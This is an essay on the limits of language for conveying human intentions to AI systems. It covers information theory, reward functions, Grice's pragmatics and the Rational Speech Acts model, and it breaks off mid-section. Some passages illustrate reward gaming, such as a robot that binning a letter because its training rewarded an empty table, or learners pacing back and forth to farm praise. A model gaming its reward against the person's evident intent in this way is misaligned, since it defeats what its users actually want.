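# Language as a limited channel for telling AI systems what we want

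## From a person's intention to a machine's behaviour

People direct many AI systems in ordinary language, asking them to draft a letter, write a program, book a flight or move a robot's arm. The request seldom contains everything the person wants. They take some of it for granted, they have not thought about other parts, and the rest would take too long to spell out. "Linguistic bottleneck" is a label for a group of arguments about this gap. The arguments concern how much a sentence can specify, how a listener fills in what it leaves open, and how much questions, demonstrations and worked problems can add. There is also a worry that a system that knows people well enough to fill the gap correctly may be hard to keep as a mere tool.

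An *intention* is what a person wants done, including conditions that the person has not stated or even noticed. A *channel* is any means by which information about the intention reaches a machine, such as a sentence, program code, a demonstration or an answer to a question. Between intention and behaviour lie three steps. The person puts part of the intention into a message, the machine interprets the message, and the machine acts. (People also revise their intentions once they see results, so the starting point can move.)

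### Clearing a table

Suppose a person tells a robot to clear a table with six objects on it. The robot can leave each object there, store it or throw it away, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible outcomes.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the remaining possibilities, so nine answers are enough to identify one outcome among 512, and ten are enough for 1,024. Identifying one of 729 equally likely outcomes takes log₂ 729, or about 9.5 bits.

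The person has one of three rules in mind: throw away the paper things, the used things, or the cups. Everything else goes into storage.

| Object | Paper rule | Used rule | Cup rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used paper cup | throw away | throw away | throw away |
| Clean paper cup | throw away | store | throw away |
| Used china cup | store | throw away | throw away |
| Clean china cup | store | store | throw away |
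| Unopened letter | throw away | store | store |
| Dirty plate | store | throw away | store |

The three rules give the same result only for the used paper cup, but "Clear the table" fits all of them. This is *underspecification*, where a message fits several outcomes and the speaker may not accept all of them.

A listener also has a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to possible intentions before the message arrives. Few people want unopened post in the bin, so a robot with a sensible prior would give the paper rule a low probability once it detected the letter. Keeping the letter safe is an *implicit constraint*, a condition the speaker expects the robot to meet but does not state.

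### Where the path breaks

Suppose a person wants a robot to clear a table and throw away only what has been used, but it also throws away an unused letter. Perhaps the person said only "clear the table", which didn't specify what to throw away. Or perhaps they said "throw away only what has been used", and the robot misread this, classing the letter as used because someone had written on the envelope. The robot may also have interpreted the instruction correctly but thrown the letter away anyway, because its training had rewarded an empty table and the bin was nearer than the cupboard.

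The letter is in the bin in all three cases, so the person cannot tell from the result which failure occurred. A fuller message fixes the first failure and a better interpreter fixes the second, but neither helps when the robot understood the person and did something else.

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, describe a system that is asked to fix a software bug but doesn't understand that the fix must be backward compatible, meaning that it must still work with what people built on the older version. The bug report may have omitted the requirement, or the system may have missed it. Stating goals and preferences is not enough, they write, if the system has "misunderstood or ignored" them, and they conclude that users need ways to check its plans and actions. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Clark, who held that successful communication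 needs an open channel, signals that the other side recognises, a correct reading of the intention behind them, and control of the back-and-forth in which the parties clear things up; even when all of these are in place, the listener can still decline to act.

The harm from a failure depends on the kind of system. A *tool*, or Tool AI, returns answers or plans for people to use and does not itself pursue goals in the world. It would print a list of where each object should go, and the person could cross out the line about the letter. An *agent* chooses and takes actions to reach a goal, so the letter may be gone before anyone checks.

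### Programs

A sentence is one of several ways to convey an intention to a machine. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who works on reinforcement learning, surveyed four others in a seminar talk that, according to one listener, was about how to get machines to do what people want. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions earn the most reward, often by trial and error.

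In direct programming, which came first, the person writes the rules and the machine carries them out. Littman objected that most people find this hard, even when the rules have a simple if-then form. He cited studies in which non-programmers struggled to distinguish "if the dog goes outside while it is raining" from "if it starts raining while the dog is outside". The first rule applies when the dog goes out and the second when the rain starts, so a machine given the wrong one can leave the dog out in the rain.

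Research on smart homes, where people write rules of this kind, supports his point. Two user studies in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy* found that people interpret the rules inconsistently when the system doesn't clearly distinguish events from states. Better wording may not solve the problem. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, found that non-programmers like "when" for events and "while" for states, but that "when" may help them no more than "if" to tell the two apart. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) sorted the mistakes in such rules into ten classes and showed 153 people ready-made rules, half of them faulty. For most of the classes, the fault made it harder for people to predict what the rule would do.

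Even a rule without mistakes can leave a lot unspecified. Wang and Littman point out in *Making the Intelligent Home Smart Through...* that the basic if-then format cannot express what happens when the rule ends, how long a trigger or an action should last, or how many times the rule should run. Formal language, with its fixed rules of form and meaning, removes doubt about how the machine will interpret a message, but it does not supply the missing conditions. A person who misjudges what a rule means may believe the rule already includes them.

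### Reward functions

The next channel is a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how good they are. The person specifies what to achieve and leaves the method to the machine, which looks for the behaviour with the highest total score.

People usually score a stand-in for what they want. If the table robot gets one point for every object that leaves the table, 64 of the 729 outcomes tie for first place, since each of the six objects can go to storage or to the bin. In one of those 64 outcomes, everything goes in the bin. Littman's talk connected this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. Writing the function without any stand-in seems very difficult except in the simplest situations.

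In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 409 people program a simulated household robot to do jobs such as delivering coffee. Each person used one of four interfaces: step-by-step programs, if-then rules, goals alone, or a full specification with goals, possible actions and relevant features of the house. People did badly with the full specification and disliked it. With goals alone, they did about as well as with step-by-step programs or if-then rules, and their programs were significantly shorter.

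That is decent evidence that people can state goals to a machine, with two reservations. First, the researchers believed that even experts struggle to choose rewards, so they had participants mark each goal as high, medium or low priority instead of assigning numbers, and the software turned the marks into scores of 5, 3 or 1. Second, the simulated house had only four rooms and a small set of possible actions, which presumably left few bad ways to reach a goal.

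### Rewards inferred from behaviour

A person who cannot write down a reward function may still be able to do the task. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the person supplies behaviour and the machine looks for a reward function that would explain it. But too many functions would explain any given behaviour, including one that rewards only the exact movements the person made. The machine needs a prior over reward functions to choose between them, so somebody has to write a good prior instead of a good reward function.

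### Rewards given by hand

In Littman's fourth channel, the person watches the machine and gives each reward as it acts, instead of writing a reward function. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017), which considers this method for artificial limbs, describes the reward signal as a limited channel of communication between two goal-seeking systems. The method is slow, because the person has to be present throughout, and it goes wrong in a way that few people expect.

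In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues, including Littman, asked participants to teach a virtual dog to follow a path into a house. The dog moved on a grid of nine tiles. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the far corner, and the other four tiles were garden. After each step, participants gave feedback on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, nothing and praise (+0.5) in between.

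Of 39 participants, 36 created at least one *positive reward cycle*, a loop that returns the dog to where it started with a net gain. In one such loop, the dog cuts back through the flowerbeds, receiving two scoldings and four praises. Yet 35 of the 39 agreed that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so ignorance of what dogs like hardly explains the loops. Sixteen participants generally rewarded steps onto the path, even steps away from the house. A dog that wants as much reward as possible can then walk back and forth on the path and never reach the door.

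The arithmetic is short. Let each step on the path earn praise, worth 0.5, and let the door earn treats, worth 1. Let the dog value a reward that comes one step later at γ times its present worth, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Then:

- going in is worth 1;
- pacing forever is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ).

Pacing earns the dog more than going inside whenever γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9 pacing is worth 5, and no reward on the participants' scale is large enough to get the dog inside. A scheme that works gives a reward at the door, a large penalty for the flowers and a small penalty for every step on the path, so that the dog hurries. Hardly anyone does this unprompted. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found only one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximizing dog.

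It would be easy to conclude that people are bad teachers, but the 2019 experiments point to a mismatch between teacher and learner. Ho and colleagues also built a learner that treats feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants. It starts with a prior over possible target behaviours and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

This learner takes a biscuit to mean "that step was right", so it gains nothing by earning the same biscuit twice. In one experiment, 180 people each trained one of six algorithms, presented as a dog, for ten simulated days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two read feedback as evidence. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that read feedback as evidence learned to go reliably into the house. A simulated teacher that used rewards as incentives could train all six, so the other four were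 capable of learning the task. The human teachers did not cut their rewards when a dog exploited them. Another run with children in place of dogs gave similar results.

People do adapt a little. In a separate experiment, a dog was scripted to improve and then perform perfectly for seven days, and participants gradually reduced their rewards. By the end, the long loop through the garden no longer earned a gain distinguishable from zero, although participants still rewarded the intermediate steps.

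So the message contained the information, but the reward-maximizing dog misread it. A dog that understood what its owner wanted but cared only about biscuits would also pace up and down. One solution is to train the person. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes lessons in which people set a reward with a slider and then see the ideal value beside it. The other solution is to build learners that interpret feedback as people mean it. The second looks more promising because Ho's participants changed their feedback little as they watched a dog walk in circles, though they had received no lessons.

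Unlike direct programming, all three reward-based channels lack a natural place for a plain rule. Someone who wants a car to stop at red lights can penalise crashes and hope that the car learns to connect them with running red lights. They can demonstrate stopping and hope that it learns that the light is the reason. They can also penalise it by hand each time it runs a red light, but it may learn to take long detours to avoid every traffic light. A driving instructor would simply tell a learner to stop when the light is red.

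## How much a sentence can specify

For the robot in the earlier example, "clear the table" rules out leaving any object where it stands, so 64 of the 729 outcomes remain. If all 729 were equally likely beforehand, specifying one takes about 9.5 bits. The sentence conveys about 3.5 of those bits, and the other 6 are needed to pick one of the remaining 64 outcomes.

How much a sentence has to convey depends on what the listener knows and can see. Adding "and throw away only what has been used" supplies the other 6 bits without naming any object, because the robot can see which cups are dirty. If the robot already knew that the person had one of three rules in mind (paper, used or cups), it would need only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to pick out the right one.

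### Stated and unstated constraints

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) give the most developed account of these limits in *Position*. They argue that natural language suits loose requests and formal language suits exact ones, and they think better AI will not change this.

They treat a task as a space of possible outputs with two sets of constraints, explicit and implicit. Each constraint is a yes-or-no test on an output. The description contains only the explicit constraints, but an output fails if it breaks either kind. In the table example, "nothing stays on the table" is explicit and "the letter survives" is implicit.

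Wagner and colleagues also arrange messages on a "ladder of specification". The top rung is *indifferent underspecification*, where the speaker would accept any outcome that fits the words, as with "use any reasonable color scheme". The second is *pragmatic underspecification*, where the speaker has preferences and expects the listener to work them out. The speaker may have a definite result in mind, trust the listener's judgement, or discover a preference only on seeing a result they dislike. The third is *full specification*, where the message contains every relevant detail, as program code does. The bottom rung is *overspecification*, which adds redundancy such as "a cat, not a dog". This makes the message longer but guards against misreading.

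Whether a sentence fully specifies a request depends on what the speaker cares about. "Clear the table" is complete if the person doesn't care where the objects go, in which case the robot is free to put the china in the bin, but it is badly incomplete if they care what happens to a letter on it. The robot can't tell from the words alone which case it is in, so it has to rely on pragmatic inference, which means working out what the speaker meant from what they chose to say.

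### The crossover threshold

Wagner and colleagues next ask when a description in natural language takes fewer bits than writing the output directly in a formal language. They write Y for the output the user envisions, T for the task, U for the description and Ŷ for the machine's output. When the user writes in natural language, these form the chain Y → T → U → Ŷ, in which each step depends only on the one before it.

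The *entropy* H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to identify Y, which is 9.5 for the table. The *mutual information* I(Y; Ŷ) is the number of bits by which knowing Ŷ reduces uncertainty about Y. A standard result, the *data processing inequality*, says that information about the start of such a chain can never increase along the way:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ H(Y)

The machine's output cannot reflect more of this particular user's intention than the description contained, however capable the machine is. It may still guess well, because a good prior makes sensible outputs likely, but guessing adds no information about this user.

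*Task specificity*, written σ, is the least mutual information needed to make the output acceptable with high probability. When all outputs are equally likely, σ is the logarithm of the ratio of possible outputs to acceptable ones. It is 3.5 bits for someone who wants only an empty table and 9.5 bits for someone who wants one exact arrangement.

The last quantity is the *translation gap*, Δ, the average number of extra bits needed when a general-purpose language is used in a special domain. An efficient code gives short names to whatever comes up often. Suppose that half the objects to be named in a café are cups, a quarter are plates and a quarter are letters. The best code uses 1 bit for a cup and 2 bits for each of the others, which averages 1.5 bits. A code made for a place where plates are twice as common as cups would use 1 bit for a plate and 2 for each of the others. In the café it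 averages 1.75 bits, so the gap is 0.25 bits. In general, Δ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the distribution of outputs in the domain to the distribution that natural language is suited to, and it is never negative. Wagner and colleagues give the example of yellow bananas, which are common in pictures, although the phrase "yellow banana" is uncommon in text because readers already assume the colour.

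They conclude that a natural-language description costs at least σ + Δ. A formal one costs H(Y) + R, where R is the *redundancy* of the formal language, the bits it uses beyond the minimum. This cost does not depend on σ, because they take the formal language to be the format of the output itself, which always specifies everything. Natural language can then be shorter only when

σ < σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ

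Suppose the robot accepts a code with 2 bits for each object, 12 bits in total, so R is 2.5. Suppose also that Δ is 4, which puts the threshold σ* at 8 bits. Someone who wants only an empty table needs at least 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 bits of English, which may be shorter than the code. Specifying one exact arrangement takes at least 13.5 bits of English, so someone who wants that should send the code.

Wagner and colleagues find the same pattern in other fields. "Make a bar chart of sales data" is an efficient request, but software for daily use has to meet many requirements about errors and security. "Relaxing piano music" describes many pieces, so a composer who wants one particular piece is better off using musical notation.

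### Describing an image exactly

Their numerical example is a colour image of 250 by 250 pixels. Each pixel has three 8-bit colour values, so the image takes 250 × 250 × 3 × 8 = 1,500,000 bits. A character from a 32-character alphabet carries at most 5 bits, so a text that singles out one such image from all the others needs at least 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel.

That figure assumes text with no predictable patterns. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that real English carries only about 1 bit per character, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses his estimate in its calculations. At that rate, the description would be 1.5 million characters long.

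But nearly all of those possible images are visual noise that nobody wants. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites work in which a generative model rebuilt realistic images from a caption and a small amount of coarse image data, using 0.003 bits per pixel. If that rate held for an image this small, the message would be about 190 bits long. Part of that message isn't language, and the rebuilt image resembles the original without matching it pixel for pixel. Still, most people who ask for a picture probably just want one of a certain kind, and the 300,000 characters are needed only to specify one exact image.

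### Problems with the proof

Wagner and colleagues give a short proof that a natural-language description needs at least σ + Δ bits. The description must carry at least σ bits about Y, and putting those bits into natural language "incurs the translation gap", Δ. But they define Δ over complete outputs, so it measures the extra bits needed to identify one output exactly. They then add all of Δ for descriptions that identify only part of an output.

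This can't be right, because it fails when σ = 0. In that case the user will accept anything, so no message is needed, but the formula gives a minimum of Δ bits.

The same holds in the café for a partial description. Crockery makes up three quarters of the objects both there and in the place the other code was made for, so the gap is zero for someone who only has to say "crockery" or "letter". The whole 0.25 bits comes from telling cups and plates apart. In general, the gap for a partial description can be anywhere from zero to Δ, depending on which distinctions the speaker has to make.

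The theorem still holds for exact requests, where only one output will do. The English description then needs all the extra bits in the gap, so the formal language is shorter if R is smaller than Δ. Below full specification, the formula for σ* no longer holds. In the table example, the formula puts an 8-bit task exactly at the threshold, where English is no shorter than the 12-bit code. If the distinctions in that task needed only 1 extra bit, English could do it in 9. So many domains probably have some crossover, but it may lie much closer to full specification than the formula suggests.

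Wagner and colleagues expect R to be smaller than Δ because people design formal languages for their domains. That is plausible but needs testing, since some formats are wasteful. Xie and Alanwar report that a language model trained mainly on text compressed small image patches to 43.4% of their size, against 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. This shows that a format designed for images can fit them worse than a general model does, though it is not a direct counterexample, because compressing a picture differs from describing it in words.

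It is also questionable whether the formal route always takes the same effort. Wagner and colleagues' definition allows a formal expression to denote a set of objects, so a formal language can leave things open too. "For every object, if used then bin, else store" can be a line of code, and like the English sentence, it doesn't list the objects. Similarly, some software lets people state goals and leaves the method to a robot. The theorem compares English with writing out the finished product, which is only one use of formal languages.

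### Shared context and new notation

The chain Y → T → U → Ŷ assumes that the machine learns about the user's intention from the description alone. A robot that can see the table and has worked in the house for a year has other sources. If S stands for everything it knows from them, the bound becomes

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; S) + I(Y; U | S)

where the last term is what the description adds for a listener who already knows S. The description now has to supply only σ − I(Y; S) bits. Zheng and Meister give an example. A paralysed person with a robotic exoskeleton could control it with a few words, such as "Siri: sip beer", if the robot predicted their most likely requests.

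Formal messages also rely on context. The 12-bit code for the table is useless unless the person and the robot have already agreed on which six objects it covers and in what order. A comparison that assumes this agreement should also assume that the robot knows the English speaker is talking about the table.

This also weakens the claim that natural language is inefficient because it has to cover everything. Wagner and colleagues prove that the average translation gap grows with the variety of domains a language serves. The term that grows is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much the domains differ. But with n equally likely domains it can't exceed log₂ n bits, because a speaker could name the domain in that many bits and then use a code suited to it. For a thousand domains that is less than 10 bits, far below 1.5 million. A large gap must have another cause, perhaps that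 English has no compact way to describe exact shapes and positions even when everyone knows the topic is pictures.

People can fix that too by defining new notation in ordinary language. Someone could tell the robot, "I'll read out one letter for each object, from left to right, S for store and B for bin." After that, "BSBSSB" specifies where all six objects go. The person only has to give the definition once, and every later message is about as short as a formal one. If the definition takes 100 bits and the person uses it 100 times, it adds an average of 1 bit per message.

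Mathematics depends heavily on this method. Xie and Alanwar describe an analysis of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in the formal language Lean, where definitions build on earlier ones. A definition written out in full grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, but its length stays roughly constant when it refers to earlier definitions by name.

Wagner and colleagues would presumably call the robot's new notation a hybrid of natural and formal language. They recommend such hybrids, for instance describing a picture's subject in words and its layout with a sketch. That advice is sensible with or without the theorem. But they also claim that even a perfect model can't escape the overhead of natural language. This claim is hard to maintain if a speaker can define a better code in a sentence or two and the listener sticks to it.

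### Repeated attempts

People also develop shorthand without defining it. In a *repeated reference game*, one player describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out from a set, and both then learn whether the choice was right. The descriptions become much shorter over several rounds. Xie and Alanwar mention a case in which a long description of an ice skater with both arms out in front shrank to "the ice skater". The labels also tend to be specific to the pair that made them.

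When a listener can't learn from repeated requests, only the speaker can adapt. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) studied people who wrote prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The system returned four images for each prompt, and users often revised the wording and tried again, while the model stayed the same throughout.

The researchers collected 693,528 prompts written between 23 January and 1 March 2023 in one of Midjourney's public channels for newcomers. They dropped some, including prompts that contained images or weren't in English, which left 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users. A program then grouped consecutive prompts with enough words in common into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one user's attempts at one picture. Its grouping agreed fairly well with one researcher's manual sorting of 500 prompts.

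As a sign of satisfaction, they used *upscaling*, a request for a larger version of one of the four images. Users upscaled an image from a quarter of the prompts, and those prompts differed a little from the rest:

| Average for each prompt | Upscaled | Not upscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.67 | 14.78 |
| Words per sentence | 14.19 | 12.63 |
| Depth of grammatical structure | 6.19 | 6.00 |
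| Share of "magic words" | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Repeated words, relative to length | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |
| Concreteness, from 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

"Magic words" are terms such as "8K" and "highly detailed" that add little content but that users believe improve the picture. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here GPT-2. All the differences were statistically significant except the one in concreteness.

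Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied how prompts changed in the 645 threads with at least ten prompts. Over the first ten attempts, prompts became longer, more repetitive and grammatically more complex. They also contained more magic words and had lower perplexity. The researchers think this happened both because users noticed missing details and added them, and because users learned what kind of wording the model handles well.

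Wagner and colleagues take this as support for their framework. They interpret the longer prompts as users moving towards full specification, and the magic words as users narrowing the translation gap. The data fit that interpretation but don't test the crossover, because nobody measured how many bits the users needed to convey or compared prompting with drawing. The effects are also small. Upscaled prompts were less than two words longer on average, and the long threads were 0.6% of the total, so they come from people who were unusually patient or wanted something unusually exact.

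Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that threads that got longer had started short, threads that got shorter had started long, and both moved towards a similar length. They suggest there may be a range of good lengths. Some of this convergence could be regression to the mean, because they grouped the threads by whether they got longer or shorter.

The study covers only Midjourney in early 2023, and a new version came out while the researchers were still working on the paper. Its comparison with reference games will probably stay relevant longer. In those games, human partners need fewer words as they keep talking, whereas Midjourney's users wrote more. The tasks differ, since picking out a picture is easier than making one, but people have no reason to develop a shorthand if the listener can't learn it.

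### The speed of speech

Speech is a slow way to send information, which might seem to explain what instructions leave out. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers conveyed about 39 bits per second in all of them. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), ten native speakers of each language read out 15 short texts about daily situations. A syllable carried between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language, measured by how hard it was to predict from the syllable before. People spoke faster in languages whose syllables carried less information.

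Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour in general conveys about 10 bits per second. For example, a skilled typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English carries about 1 bit per character, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. The same method gives 13 bits per second for a listener following a talk at 160 words a minute.

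That is a third of the figure from Coupé and colleagues, which Zheng and Meister also list. The gap is probably due to how much context each method uses. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the previous one, while Shannon's estimate uses much more of the preceding text, so each new character is easier to predict. The other rates in Zheng and Meister's survey run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Xie and Alanwar note an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept such a limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement.

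These rates count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not.

A low rate explains why a long message takes a long time, but not why a short message leaves something out. The person who said "clear the table" left out 6 bits, which would have taken 0.6 seconds to say at 10 bits per second. They either assumed the robot would spare the letter or didn't think about the letter at all.

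Elon Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" in communicating with computers, which his company Neuralink aims to solve with brain implants. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second with an implant, and that he could just as well use a telephone. Even if they are wrong about the speed, an implant can't transmit a preference that the person hasn't formed yet.

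The rate does matter when someone wants something complicated and knows exactly what it is. Conveying the 1.5 million bits of the small image would take almost 11 hours at 39 bits per second, and about 42 hours at 10.

Only some of the bits in a sentence are about the outcome. "Clear the table" has 15 characters, counting spaces, so it carries roughly 15 bits by Shannon's estimate. Only 3.5 of them concern where the six objects go. Most of the others presumably distinguish this request from everything else the person might have said.

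### Dijkstra and the language called "human"

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra opposed programming in ordinary language, which people hoped would make their work easier by shifting some of it to the machine. He argued that communicating across an interface is also work, so the choice of interface affects the total amount of work as well as how it is divided, and a bad choice can make both sides work harder.

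His evidence was the history of mathematics. He claimed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that progress came with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Formal texts have to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude a lot of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native languages. He thought natural language feels natural largely because people can so easily use it to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He guessed that if people had only ever been able to use ordinary language with computers, computer science would have consisted mainly of working out how to get from ordinary language to a formal system.

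Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, took the opposite view at a London technology event in June 2025. Wagner and colleagues quote him as saying that there is a new programming language called "human". He said that computing used to be open to tens of millions of people out of billions, and that now anyone can program a computer by asking it nicely.

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in native languages would be as hard to make as to use. People have since made such machines. In a 2025 survey of software developers that Wagner and colleagues cite, 84% reported using AI tools, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it, which gives some support to his worry that they would be hard to use.

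Huang is right that people can now get a working program without learning a programming language, but the system usually produces it by translating their request into one. The compiler (the program that prepares code to run) or the tests can then catch many mistakes that would go unnoticed in English. So formal languages still serve the purpose Dijkstra valued them for, even when no person writes in them. His guess about a world that started with ordinary language also seems to have held up better than his prediction, because a user who defines notation for a machine in plain English is doing what he described.

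His argument covers only one kind of mistake, though. Formal rules can reject text that makes no sense, but a program that puts an unopened letter in the bin is meaningful and will run without an error message.

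## How a listener fills in what was left unsaid

Most people asked to clear a table leave an unopened letter alone, even if nobody mentions it. They know roughly what other people want, and they assume the speaker said as much as the situation called for. Requests on the pragmatic rung of Wagner and colleagues' ladder depend on a listener who can use the same knowledge and make the same assumption.

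### Cooperation

The standard account of how listeners do this comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he starts from a *cooperative principle*, which says that people in a conversation generally contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He divides it into four kinds of maxim:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
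- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice thought similar expectations apply to other kinds of cooperation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

Because listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, a speaker can convey things without saying them. Grice called these unstated meanings *implicatures*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a driver says he is low on petrol, and another person replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver can infer that the other person believes it is open. The other person can cancel the implicature by adding "but I don't know whether it is open", which doesn't contradict the reply.

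A person who tells a robot to "throw away the used things" suggests that it should keep everything else, but they can add "and the letter, it's only advertising" without contradicting themselves. So a machine should treat an inferred constraint as less firm than a stated one.

Grice wrote his maxims for exchanging information and said they would need generalising to cover directing other people's actions. The maxims fit instructions well when the speaker has thought of everything that matters. But a person who hasn't noticed the letter hasn't chosen to leave it out, so the robot can infer nothing from their silence and has only its prior to rely on in keeping the letter safe.

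### Common ground

Even a cooperative listener goes wrong if the two sides have different things in mind. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare conversation to a piano duet, in which both players have to be playing the same piece. They argue that people can't begin to coordinate on content without a large amount of *common ground*, meaning mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. (Grice's lectures brought this term into the field too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*.)

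Two people can hold the same belief without it being mutual. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, but that alone doesn't make the belief common ground.

Suppose a robot can see a paper cup and a china cup on a table, but a jug hides the china cup from the person on the other side. The person asks for "the cup". The request could mean either cup if the robot considers only its own view, but considering the person's view leaves only the paper cup. The robot can also make a mistake by assuming that the person doesn't know about the china cup when they do.

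### The Rational Speech Acts model

Grice's maxims are too loose for a machine to apply directly, and some of his critics think they are too loose to explain all the ways people use language. Cognitive scientists have since developed a more exact version of the idea, called the *Rational Speech Acts* framework (RSA). Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three steps, where w is what the speaker has in mind and u is what they say:

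- Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ 𝓛(u, w)
- Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w)), with U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u)
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. 𝓛(u, w) is 1 if the words are true of w and 0 if they are not. The literal listener therefore spreads its probability evenly over every w that fits the words. The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right answer, and β measures how strong this preference is. The pragmatic listener considers how likely the speaker would be to choose these words for each w, and weights that by its prior P(w).

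Suppose a speaker wants one of two cups, one paper and one china, and can say only "cup" or "paper". With β = 1, the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to L₀.

| | "cup" | "paper" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability for the paper cup | 1/2 | 1 |
| Literal listener's probability for the china cup | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance of the word if the speaker wants the paper cup | 1/3 | 2/3 |
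| Chance of the word if the speaker wants the china cup | 1 | 0 |

If the two cups are equally likely beforehand, a pragmatic listener who hears "cup" gives the china cup a probability of

(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4

The word "cup" describes both objects equally well. The listener's probability for the object that isn't the paper cup rises from 1/2 to 3/4 only because someone who wanted the paper one would probably have said "paper". The inference is stronger when the speaker is more careful, and at β = 3 the probability rises to 9/10.

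### Wrong priors and wrong speakers

In this example, a speaker who wants the china cup is three times as likely to say "cup" as one who wants the paper cup. So hearing "cup" triples the odds that the speaker wants the china cup, whatever those odds were before.

Suppose the full request is "throw away the cup". Few people throw away china, so a robot might start with odds of 1 to 9 for the china cup. Tripling them gives 3 to 9, a probability of 1/4, so the robot throws away the paper cup. That will usually be right. But if the china cup is cracked and the person wants to get rid of it, a prior that suits most households has outweighed a correct inference from the words.

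The listener's model of the speaker can be wrong in several ways. Some people say "cup" whichever cup they want, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Their choice of word carries no information about which cup they want, so the probability that they want the china cup is still 1/2. A robot that assumes a careful speaker will fetch the china cup every time and be wrong half the time, although it predicts an error rate of only a quarter. The error is worse if the person can't see the china cup, because the robot assigns a probability of 3/4 to an object that the person doesn't know is there.

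The result also depends on which other words the listener thinks the speaker could have used. If "china" is available too, someone who wants the china cup would probably say "china", and the probability after "cup" goes back to 1/2. A real speaker has countless alternatives, and the listener has to guess which ones the speaker considered.

A literal listener would stay at 1/2 in all these cases and so at least recognise its uncertainty. Sumers and colleagues warn that pragmatic inferences are wrong whenever the listener's model of the speaker is wrong, and cite earlier work suggesting that it is safest to assume people are not trying to teach.

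### Instructions and descriptions

A speaker can also choose between an *instruction*, such as "throw away that cup", and a *description* of what is good, bad or true, such as "chipped cups are no use to me". With a description, the listener has to decide what to do. Sumers and colleagues asked which one a helpful speaker should choose, assuming the speaker wants the listener to act well, not just be well informed.

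The game is about picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green is worth +2, red 0, blue −2, spotted +1, solid 0 and striped −1, and a mushroom is worth the sum of its colour and texture. A tourist visits several patches, each with three different mushrooms, and picks one mushroom from each patch. A guide who knows the values and can see the first patch sends the tourist a single message. If the message is an instruction, the tourist picks the named mushroom wherever it grows and picks at random in the other patches. If it is a description, such as "blue is worth −2", the tourist picks the mushroom that looks best given that information.

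The number of patches that the message must serve is the *horizon*, H. The guide wants the highest average reward over all of them:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

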